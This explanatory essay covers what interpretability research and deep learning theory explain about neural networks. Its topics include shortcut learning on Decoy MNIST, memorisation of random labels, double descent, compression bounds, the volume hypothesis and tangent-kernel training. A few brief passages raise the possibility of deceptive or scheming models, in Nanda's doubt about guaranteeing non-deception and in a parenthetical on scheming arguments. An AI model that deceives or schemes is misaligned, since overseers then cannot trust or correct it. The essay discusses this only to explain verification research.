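# What interpretability has explained about why neural networks work, and what theory has not

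## What it would mean to know why a neural network works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as a probability for each object the photograph might show. A computer sets the weights through a process called training, so no engineer chooses them one by one. The computer starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs are close to the right answers on a collection of examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, and it produced today's large language models, which have billions of weights.

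Handwritten digits make a convenient small case. The MNIST collection holds 70,000 of them, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. By convention, 60,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a network with two intermediate layers, of 50 and 30 neurons, on these digits. Each of the 50 neurons multiplies all 784 pixel values by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The 30 neurons of the next layer do the same to those 50 results, and a final layer converts their outputs into ten probabilities, one per digit. The network has about 41,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

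Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, and this measure is the loss. For a classifier it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the average loss step by step. The computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

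θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size.

A low loss on the training images means little by itself, since a lookup table could achieve it. The goal is generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. The network of Ross and colleagues generalised, getting 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images right. Problems arise under distribution shift, when later inputs differ in kind from the ones used for training and testing, for example because the digits come from another country or a dirty scanner.

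In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four ingredients of a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task that the loss expresses, and the learning rule. They note that a researcher can record every weight and intermediate value at every step. They attribute the difficulty of understanding these systems to complexity, because the ingredients interact in too many dimensions at once and natural data cannot be described simply. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the parameters and the intermediate results, or activations, are all visible, but "We just don't know what any of it means."

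### Four questions and a misleading patch

Someone who asks why a network works may be asking any of four things:

1. What function does the network compute, and through what internal steps?
2. Why did training arrive at that function, when others fit the same examples?
3. Why does the function work on new data?
4. What can anyone guarantee about inputs that nobody has tested?

It is quite possible to have a decent answer to one of these and very little on the rest. Ross and colleagues built such a case on purpose. They stamped a 4-by-4 grey square, a sort of watermark, into a randomly chosen corner of every MNIST image. In the training images the shade of the square followed the label exactly: 255 − 25y for the digit y, so that every 3 carried a square of shade 180 and every 7 a square of shade 80. In the test images they picked the shades at random. The same small network now scored 99.6%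 on the training images, better than on plain digits, and 55% on the test images. (Decoy MNIST, as they named the result, was still a popular benchmark in 2025, according to *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025).)

To see what the network's answers depended on, they computed input gradients, which measure how much the output probabilities would shift if each pixel's brightness changed slightly. They also ran LIME, an existing method that alters an input in many ways and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Both methods indicated that the answers depended on the corner. The network had labeled one image of a 7 as a 3, and both methods traced the error to the square.

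So the researchers knew what the function depended on, which answers much of the question about mechanism, but not all of it. A network that used only the square would get about 10% of the test images right, because the random shades carry no information about the digit. This network got 55% right, so it must have used the strokes as well. A map of important pixels does not show how the layers combine the two kinds of evidence.

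Why training led to the square is a separate question. The strokes were also available, and the same architecture can classify by them with 96% accuracy. Ross and colleagues made a toy dataset of 5-by-5 colour images that a network could classify using either of two rules: the four corner pixels all matched, or the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differed. Each time they trained the network from new random weights, it learned the corner rule. When they added a penalty to the loss for sensitivity to the corners, it learned the other rule. The network could therefore implement either rule, but something about ordinary training favoured the corner rule. This is an example of inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data.

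A popular candidate explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) applies the term to a harsher version of the digit task, in which the label-revealing patch takes up half of the picture and an ordinarily trained network does only slightly better than guessing. But the term does not explain why comparing four corners should count as simpler than comparing three neighbours. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise some notion of complexity and, if so, which one. They write that theorists have so far characterised the bias precisely only in highly specific settings.

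The name also doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reported a fall from 98.7% to 72.5%, with patches in all four corners and a type of network designed for images. Ross and colleagues saw a fall from 96% to 55%. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a theory of why training settles on the patch would have to explain how far it does so in each case.

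Whether a network generalises depends on which new data it is tested on. The patch network would presumably have scored close to 99% on fresh images that kept the training rule for the squares, and by the usual measure that would have made it an excellent generaliser. Even for plain digits, a complete list of the strokes that matter would not explain why a network fitted to one set of images is right on 96% of another set, when a great many functions that fit the first would fail on the second.

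A test score does support one kind of guarantee. If future images come from the same source as the 10,000 test images, the error rate on them will very probably lie within half a percentage point of the measured one. This follows from ordinary sampling statistics, but it depends on the images coming from the same source, a condition the random shades violate. A test score can't support a guarantee about every possible input, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ different grey images of this size, a number with almost 1,900 digits, and any test set covers only a negligible fraction of them.

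Watermarks also get into real data by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers with excellent test scores on the same public photographs. One of them, an older kind of model that is not a neural network, recognised horses largely by a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from car to horse. The other classifier, a deep network, based its answers on the horse and rider. But deep networks can exploit watermarks too. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a neural network, VGG16, that exploits watermarks of Chinese characters on pictures of cartons.

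Inspecting a network and finding no flaw is fairly weak evidence that it has none. The deep network whose horse detector looked sound also had a flaw, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they checked its heatmaps (pictures of which pixels mattered) by eye for all 20 classes. They discovered only after grouping the heatmaps automatically that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the image, which was mostly featureless blue for aeroplanes.

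### Two research programmes

A heatmap shows which parts of an input mattered for one decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such explanations from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network solves a whole class of problems. Researchers in this field decompose a trained network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test those hypotheses.

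Interpretability research often uses the terms "feature" and "circuit." A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a wheel. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives an example from early work on image networks, in which a neuron that detects cars combines input from neurons that detect wheels with evidence that the wheels are below and other visual signals. "Feature" has no agreed formal definition, and Simon and colleagues list finding one among the field's open problems.

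Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as having knowledge of its mechanisms that lets someone predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. The first condition is much more demanding than the second. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would come close to guaranteeing how the network behaves, while a practical goal may need only a partial and approximate account of one component.

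Deep learning theory instead gives mathematical accounts of how the same networks train and why they work on new data. Simon and colleagues recount that earlier theory gave clean guarantees for simple models, but that deep networks then trained and generalised better than those guarantees could explain. They believe a successor is taking shape, a quantitative theory of training dynamics and coarse statistics that they propose to call learning mechanics. It favours accurate predictions about the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case, so a finished theory of this type could explain why training usually produces a good digit classifier without guaranteeing that any particular classifier is good.

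Simon and colleagues compare the two programmes to natural sciences. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology, with the biology connecting the other two. They argue that meaningful categories are hard to express as equations. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats given the pixels, so interpretability remains largely qualitative, whereas laws of training are quantitative but too low-level to determine what a component means. They also suggest that training may explain a network's mechanisms as evolution explains organisms. Nanda draws the same parallel, noting that both processes nudge a system towards better performance an enormous number of times, and that nothing in either favours results that humans can understand.

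The analogy captures the difference in levels well, but it makes the field seem more advanced than it is. Biologists can rely on physics that already works, whereas interpretability researchers do not yet have a comparable theory. Simon and colleagues are arguing for a research programme, and their title puts its theory in the future tense.

### How researchers rate their own understanding

People who build or study neural networks tend to think they are poorly understood. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and Anthropic's undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states that "nobody understands how large language models work". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a trained network as a web of connections that "no human can easily decipher". In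 Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared building such systems to growing a tomato from seed. One can water the plant and weed around it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" In April 2026, Simon and colleagues called the field's understanding "primitive".

These people do not all mean the same shortfall. Simon and colleagues mean that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, apply a much stricter standard. They compare neural networks with the chess program Deep Blue, whose builders could have explained every number inside it. They estimate that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be,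 and acknowledge that this is a guess.

Nanda entered the field thinking that researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He now says this "hasn't really panned out", although he counts several useful results. He doesn't expect interpretability or anything else to guarantee that a model is not deceptive. Amodei is more hopeful and would bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years of his essay. Their positions are closer than they sound, because the check-up Amodei describes would have a high probability of finding problems but could still miss some.

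Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as intended. Guarantees matter for this because a capable model will meet inputs that nobody tried and may fail on them, as the digit classifier did when the shades changed. Alignment verification means finding evidence or a proof that the model will act as intended on those inputs too. Amodei argues that developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms will struggle to rule out harmful behaviour.

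The same four questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow, beginning with networks that fit labels assigned at random.

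## Networks that can memorise random labels yet generalise on real ones

In the mid-2010s, successful image classifiers often had far more weights than training images but still did well on new images. The usual explanation was that the architecture, or some part of the training procedure, kept them from memorising. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by training networks on data they could fit only by memorising it.

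The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any training settings. One ship might be labelled "frog" and the next "cat", so nothing in a picture helped to predict its label. Their main network, a small version of Inception, has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image. It got 100% of the random labels right, and the other designs got at least 99.3%. On the test images they all scored about 10%, the same as guessing. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels.

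With the true labels, the same Inception network also reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly after the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise.

Regularisation explains only part of the good test scores. The term covers techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as training on randomly cropped copies of the images, penalising large weights (weight decay) or randomly switching off parts of a layer during training (dropout). On CIFAR-10, cropping and weight decay together raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%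 without it. But guessing would get 0.1%, so most of the network's success must have another source. These techniques also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels, although one smaller CIFAR-10 network, AlexNet, failed to fit them with weight decay.

### Why counting what a network could fit fails

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the classical theory that these results challenge. The theory concerns the set of all functions a network could compute with some choice of weights. If this set is limited enough for the amount of data, then with high probability every function in it has a test error close to its training error, so the gap will be small whichever one training picks.

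Theorists measure how limited the set is by its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is very close to the random-label experiment. For two classes, written +1 and −1, it is

R = average over random labels σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where h ranges over the functions in the set, and the sum is largest when h agrees with all n random labels. A network that can fit any random labels has R close to 1, the maximum, and bounds based on R then allow any test error at all.

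The same problem affects any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples, because it must give the same figure for true labels as for random ones. With random labels, training error was 0% and test error about 90%, so a valid bound has to allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. With true labels the gap was 14 points, but the bound still guarantees nothing better than guessing.

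Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each, which comes to about 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such weights, but in their experiment ordinary training did find weights that fitted the random labels.

The number of weights doesn't measure capacity either. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the curves sin(αx) have infinite capacity, even though α is their only adjustable number. They also stress that the experiment didn't refute any theorem. The classical results guarantee good generalisation for every possible source of data if capacity is limited. A network whose capacity isn't limited can still do well on photographs, but the theory doesn't explain why.

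### Benign overfitting and double descent

Classical statistics treats a perfect fit to noisy data as a warning sign, because a function that reproduces every label has also learned the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomising different fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted all the labels each time, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. So the networks were learning from the correct labels while memorising the others. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits noise perfectly and still predicts well.

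Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise an analysis by Bartlett and colleagues of how linear models can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which gives the model its predictive accuracy, and a spiky part, which makes the function pass through the noisy points but barely affects predictions elsewhere.

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a related effect of model size, called double descent, in neural networks, decision trees and other methods. As a model grows, test error first falls and then rises, as textbook theory predicts. It peaks around the size at which the model is barely large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size, test error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

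Linear regression shows how a second descent is possible. Fitting n examples exactly with d weights means solving n equations in d unknowns. When d equals n, there is usually one solution, and it must fit every noisy example even if that requires large weights. When d is greater than n, there are infinitely many solutions, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose there is one example, all its features equal 1, and the right output is 2. With one feature, the weight must be 2, and its square is 4. With two features, gradient descent makes each weight 1, so the squares sum to 2. With three, it makes each weight 2/3, so the squares sum to 4/3. Extra features let the model fit the same data with smaller weights, which usually make the function smoother.

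Models with smaller weights do not always generalise better. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST digit images with a standard filter before fitting a linear model, the size of the solution (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### A bound that depends on compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. He notes that physicists described double descent as early as 1989, and he reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour with much simpler models. One is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows steeply with the power of x. It fits a simple pattern with a simple curve, because low powers are penalised least, but it can also fit pure noise by using high powers. Another is a Gaussian process, a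 classical statistical method, which fits partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well, as the networks did.

Wilson recommends allowing a very wide range of functions and preferring the simpler ones among those that fit the data. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what a model can represent. He argues that decades-old theorems already explain why this approach works.

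The simplest of them is short enough to derive here. Fix a coding language before seeing the training data, and let K be the number of bits needed to write down a function in it. For a single function chosen in advance, the probability that its error on n independent examples falls more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result. But training picks its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover all functions at once. To arrange this, take the total probability of failure that one will accept, δ, and give each function a share of 2⁻ᴷδ. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a function's share and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

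test error ≤ training error + √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights or on the range of functions the network could have computed. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a function that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error at most 0.26 above its training error. For a function of a million bits, the added term is about 2.6, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee anything better than guessing among ten classes, the compressed size K must be below about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The small Inception network takes up nearly 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight.

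Unlike the classical measures, this bound distinguishes networks fitted to random labels from those fitted to true ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. Any function that reproduces them all must contain at least that much information, so the bound's added term is above 1 however well someone compresses the function. True labels have patterns, so a much shorter description might fit them. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure.

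To compute the bound, a researcher trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses the file, and puts the error and the compressed size into the formula. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. To get that figure from the formula above, the network would have to compress to about 4,000 bits, even if it made no training errors. Lotfi and colleagues used PAC-Bayes bounds, a refined version that can save bits by describing a region of good weight settings instead of one exact setting.

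More recently, researchers have extended these bounds to language models with billions of weights. This was difficult because the loss on a single token (a word or part of a word) has no upper limit, and the tokens in a text are not independent. According to Wilson, the resulting bounds are non-vacuous, meaning that they guarantee better performance than guessing, and some become tighter as models grow. They apply to the average loss at predicting text and do not guarantee what a model will do when given a task.

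Even for image classifiers, a test set of 10,000 images gives a much tighter guarantee of a network's performance than the compression bound does under the same assumptions. The bound is valuable mainly as an explanation, so its worth depends on whether it explains enough about why networks generalise.

The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* expresses doubt that any bound of this type can explain why networks generalise. A bound is a theorem that one checks by reading the proof, not a scientific theory, which makes predictions that could turn out false. In experiments the post cites, networks that scored as more complex on many measures from published bounds tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, the opposite of what the bounds suggest.

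Sterkenburg and colleagues object more specifically that compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the language chosen to describe them, and a different language can make a short function long. Lotfi and colleagues' appeal to the large amount of structure in real datasets is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the explanation now relies on the word "simplicity" where it used to rely on a theorem.

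That seems slightly unfair to Wilson, since the compression bound is a theorem about individual functions and holds in any language fixed in advance. If training returns a function that fits the data and compresses well, the bound explains why its test error is low, but not why real data allow such a function or why training finds it among all the others that fit. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He also regards neural networks' ability to learn their own internal representations as distinctive and poorly understood. His polynomial has fixed representations, as do networks in the so-called lazy regime.

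### Where the preference for simple functions comes from

One possible answer is that simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that the probability of getting a given function from random weights falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). When Mingard and colleagues later weakened this bias towards simple functions by changing how the random weights were set, generalisation became worse.

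If this is right, even a very crude learning method should generalise. Guess-and-check draws random weights again and again and stops at the first setting that fits the training data. When a share p of all settings computes the true function, the method needs about 1/p guesses on average, and log₂(1/p) can take the place of K in the compression bound. The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more of the space than those that don't. (Arguments about whether training would produce a scheming model count possibilities in a similar way.)

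The competing answer is that gradient descent itself favours simple functions, as it provably does when it finds the smallest weights in linear regression. The toy experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which a network kept learning to compare the corners of an image, doesn't show which answer is right, because the corner rule might have occupied more of the weight space or gradient descent might have reached it more easily.

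An early measurement supported the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated volumes for a small network that separates points on spirals, and most of the weight settings that fitted the training data also had very high test accuracy. In the same year, Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Wilson relies on their result to argue that the optimiser's biases are not necessary for good generalisation. But Peleg and Hein found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that widening a network improved generalisation with very few training examples, and that the benefit came from gradient descent, not the architecture. They also attributed Chiang and colleagues' result to details of the set-up, such as how the random weights were scaled.

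The disagreement continued into 2026, when Yang and colleagues measured volumes with much larger training sets and mostly supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, and asked whether the amount of data could explain the conflict. They estimated the volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, because almost no random setting fits a larger training set, which makes guess-and-check impractical.

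The experiments used small image networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the possible settings of the weights can in principle be counted. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step it flips a few weights, usually three to nine, and computes the new accuracies. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate. If the new combination's estimate is higher, it accepts the move with a probability equal to the current combination's estimate divided by the new one's. It then raises the estimate for the combination it is in. This pushes the search away from common combinations until it visits all combinations about equally often, and the estimates are then close to the true proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

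The researchers then looked for the most common test accuracy among settings with perfect training accuracy. Guess-and-check would achieve roughly this accuracy if it could be run for long enough. The table compares it with the test accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set, for MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Each cell gives two percentages, first for typical random settings and then for gradient descent.

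| Data and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
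| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Gradient descent's advantage is 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the outcome as data accumulate. Their conclusion would reconcile the earlier experiments, but the trend is less clear than it suggests. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap widened for the deeper network on MNIST. Gaps in percentage points also tend to shrink as both scores approach 100%, and the ratio of error rates does not fall consistently. On MNIST, typical random settings of the base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

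The table supports Wilson's more modest claim, that gradient descent is not necessary for respectable generalisation. Random settings that fit 600 digits typically get about three-quarters of new ones right, against 10% for guessing. But gradient descent did better in every comparison, so it must contribute more than a negligible amount at these sizes. Wilson also cites a finding that computing each step from the full training set works nearly as well as using small random batches. That suggests the randomness of the batches is not essential, but it doesn't test whether gradient descent is, because both methods use it.

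Theorists have found a case in which gradient descent is provably needed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all of it. The model is a product of several matrices, which acts like a simplified neural network. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent solves this problem well. The researchers proved that guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit the data, gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than random weights chosen without looking at the data. In the simplest version of the model, this happens because the entries of a very wide random product are almost independent, so fitting the measured sums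 gives almost no information about the rest of the table.

Depth has the opposite effect. As the researchers multiplied more matrices together, rescaling the product to keep its size constant, guess-and-check eventually generalised perfectly. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a matrix close to low rank, which this problem requires.

These results only partly carry over to other networks. Peleg and Hein found that depth made generalisation worse in both random and trained networks, while Pakman and colleagues found that depth had mixed effects and width slightly helped random settings in almost every case. Whether typical random settings generalise therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the problem. Both the architecture and gradient descent probably contribute to generalisation, but nobody has measured how much each does in a network of practical size. The largest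 network in the 2026 table has about 152,000 two-valued weights and learned from at most 600 images, while the network that memorised CIFAR-10 had ten times as many weights and learned from 50,000 images.

Pakman and colleagues note that whether a weight setting generalises also depends on which new data arrive. All the bounds above assume that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption of the uniformity of nature, but not one that the puzzle of generalisation calls into question.

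The assumption often fails for networks in use, and simplicity then doesn't protect against errors. In the earlier example, each digit image has a grey square in one corner whose shade indicates the label. A short program could find the square, read its shade and output the digit, with almost no errors on the 60,000 training images. If the program takes 1,000 bits to write down, the compression bound guarantees with 95% confidence that its error on new images is at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. This guarantee holds for new images that follow the same rule, but if the shades are random, the program gets about 90% of the images wrong.

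## Where theory predicts training in numbers

The compression bound does not explain the training process. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that learning mechanics, their proposed theory of that process, is emerging: simplified networks with exact solutions, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple laws found by experiment, an understanding of training settings such as the step size, and behaviour shared by very different networks. They want numerical predictions that experiments could contradict, so it is fair to judge each result by how well it predicts and whether it applies to networks used in practice.

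### Why linear networks learn strong patterns first

In a deep linear network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, without the usual step that sets negative totals to zero. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly how it learns, assuming very small training steps.

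They divided the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with the pattern in the outputs that tends to accompany it, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data. (Modes come from the singular value decomposition of the table of correlations between inputs and outputs.) If the data describe living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the initial weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently of the others.

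In a two-layer network, the learned strength u of a mode is the product of two weights, a in one layer and b in the other. The mode's share of the loss is ½(s − ab)², so gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). These rates leave a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal stay equal, and a² and b² are then both equal to u. The product rule gives

T du/dt = 2u(s − u)

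where T is a time constant that depends on the step size. From a starting value u₀, the mode reaches half its full strength at

t = (T/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the network learns half of a mode with s = 4 by about 1.04 T and half of a mode with s = 1 by about 3.45 T. At 1.31 T, it has learned 90% of the strong mode but only 1.4% of the weak one. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau between them.

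A single-layer network follows T du/dt = s − u instead, so every mode takes about 0.69 T to reach half strength, regardless of s. The ordering therefore comes from having two layers, because the factor 2u slows growth while the weights are small. Larger initial weights weaken the effect. With u₀ = 0.1, the two half-times are 0.46 T and 1.10 T.

This is one precise sense in which gradient descent prefers simple functions, since a network partway through training uses only a few modes. Theorists have suggested that this preference helps generalisation because noise tends to lie in the weak modes, though Simon and colleagues call this a hypothesis. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but Saxe's equation doesn't give the timing for them. In the toy experiment by Ross and colleagues, the rule is that four corner pixels match, which a linear network can't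 represent.

### The tangent kernel and lazy training

Another simplification keeps the nonlinear layers but assumes that the weights barely move. The network's output is then close to a linear function of its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the initial weights, and ∇f lists how steeply the output for input x changes with each weight. A small training step on one example x′ changes the output for another input x in proportion to

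K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel, K, in 2018. When K is large for two images, training the network on the label of one strongly affects its output for the other.

If K stays fixed, training reduces to a form of linear regression with a known solution. A researcher can compute K from the architecture and initial weights before training, and work out which functions the network will learn easily. With information about the data and the target function, the same mathematics predicts the average test error. Simon and colleagues found that these predictions closely match experiments. The theory also reproduces double descent and partly explains how an architecture favours some functions over others.

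The approximation fails in the two-weight example, where K is a² + b² = 2u, the factor that slowed learning at the start. K grows 4,000-fold as u grows from 0.001 to 4, so it is far from constant. K stays nearly constant if both weights instead start at 10 and the network subtracts 100 from their product so that its output still starts at zero. To output 4, each weight then only has to rise to about 10.2, which changes K from 200 to 208. Modes of strength 4 and 1 now reach half strength at almost the same time.

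Chizat and colleagues called this second kind of training lazy. Researchers call training rich when the network's internal representations change substantially, and they call that change feature learning. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. Multiplying the large network's output by 30 made training lazy, and its weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the small network's three neurons.

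Width has a similar effect. Suppose n neurons contribute to an output that training has to change by about 1. If the network multiplies the sum of the contributions by 1/√n, each neuron's contribution needs to change by only about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. If it multiplies the sum by 1/n, each contribution has to change by about 1. An infinitely wide network can therefore be lazy or rich, depending on how its output scales with width. Imbue (2026), the company where Simon works, argues that current networks, with widths of around 10,000, are wide enough for infinite-width approximations to be meaningful.

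The tangent kernel describes only lazy training, and it often overestimates how many examples a network needs. Theorists have proved that rich networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on certain tasks, such as those where the answer depends on only a few directions in the input. The kernel also does not learn the algorithm that trained networks use for modular addition, according to a comment on the Alignment Forum post *the paper that killed deep learning theory*. But theorists have no general account of rich training. The first open problem in Matus Telgarsky's talk slides, *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, is to find the exact conditions under which gradient descent learns features.

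For language models, the kernel may be most useful after the main training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, a modest amount of further training to adapt a trained model, is nearly lazy. They also mention kernel-based methods for tracing a model's output to particular training examples.

### Choosing the learning rate for a model nobody has trained

The analysis of wide networks led to a practical method for setting the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. When a final layer adds up the signals from n neurons, a training step adjusts all n weights in the direction that reduces the error. The effects of these adjustments add up, so the output changes in proportion to ηn. A learning rate that works for 1,000 neurons would change the output ten times too much with 10,000.

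In 2021, Yang and Hu worked out how each layer's initial weights and learning rate should depend on the network's width. They showed that any scaling under which training neither stalls nor diverges leads to one of two limits as width grows. In one, the features stay fixed during training, and in the other they continue to change. The scaling they recommend, the Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), leads to the limit where features change. With μP, an engineer can find a good learning rate on a narrow, cheap model and use it for a wide, expensive one.

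Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, using text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider with the standard set-up, but stayed nearly constant with μP. The theory thus predicts a good learning rate for a large network before anyone trains it, although Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem about infinite width doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths. Later researchers found that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width grows, and that these largely determine the best learning rate.

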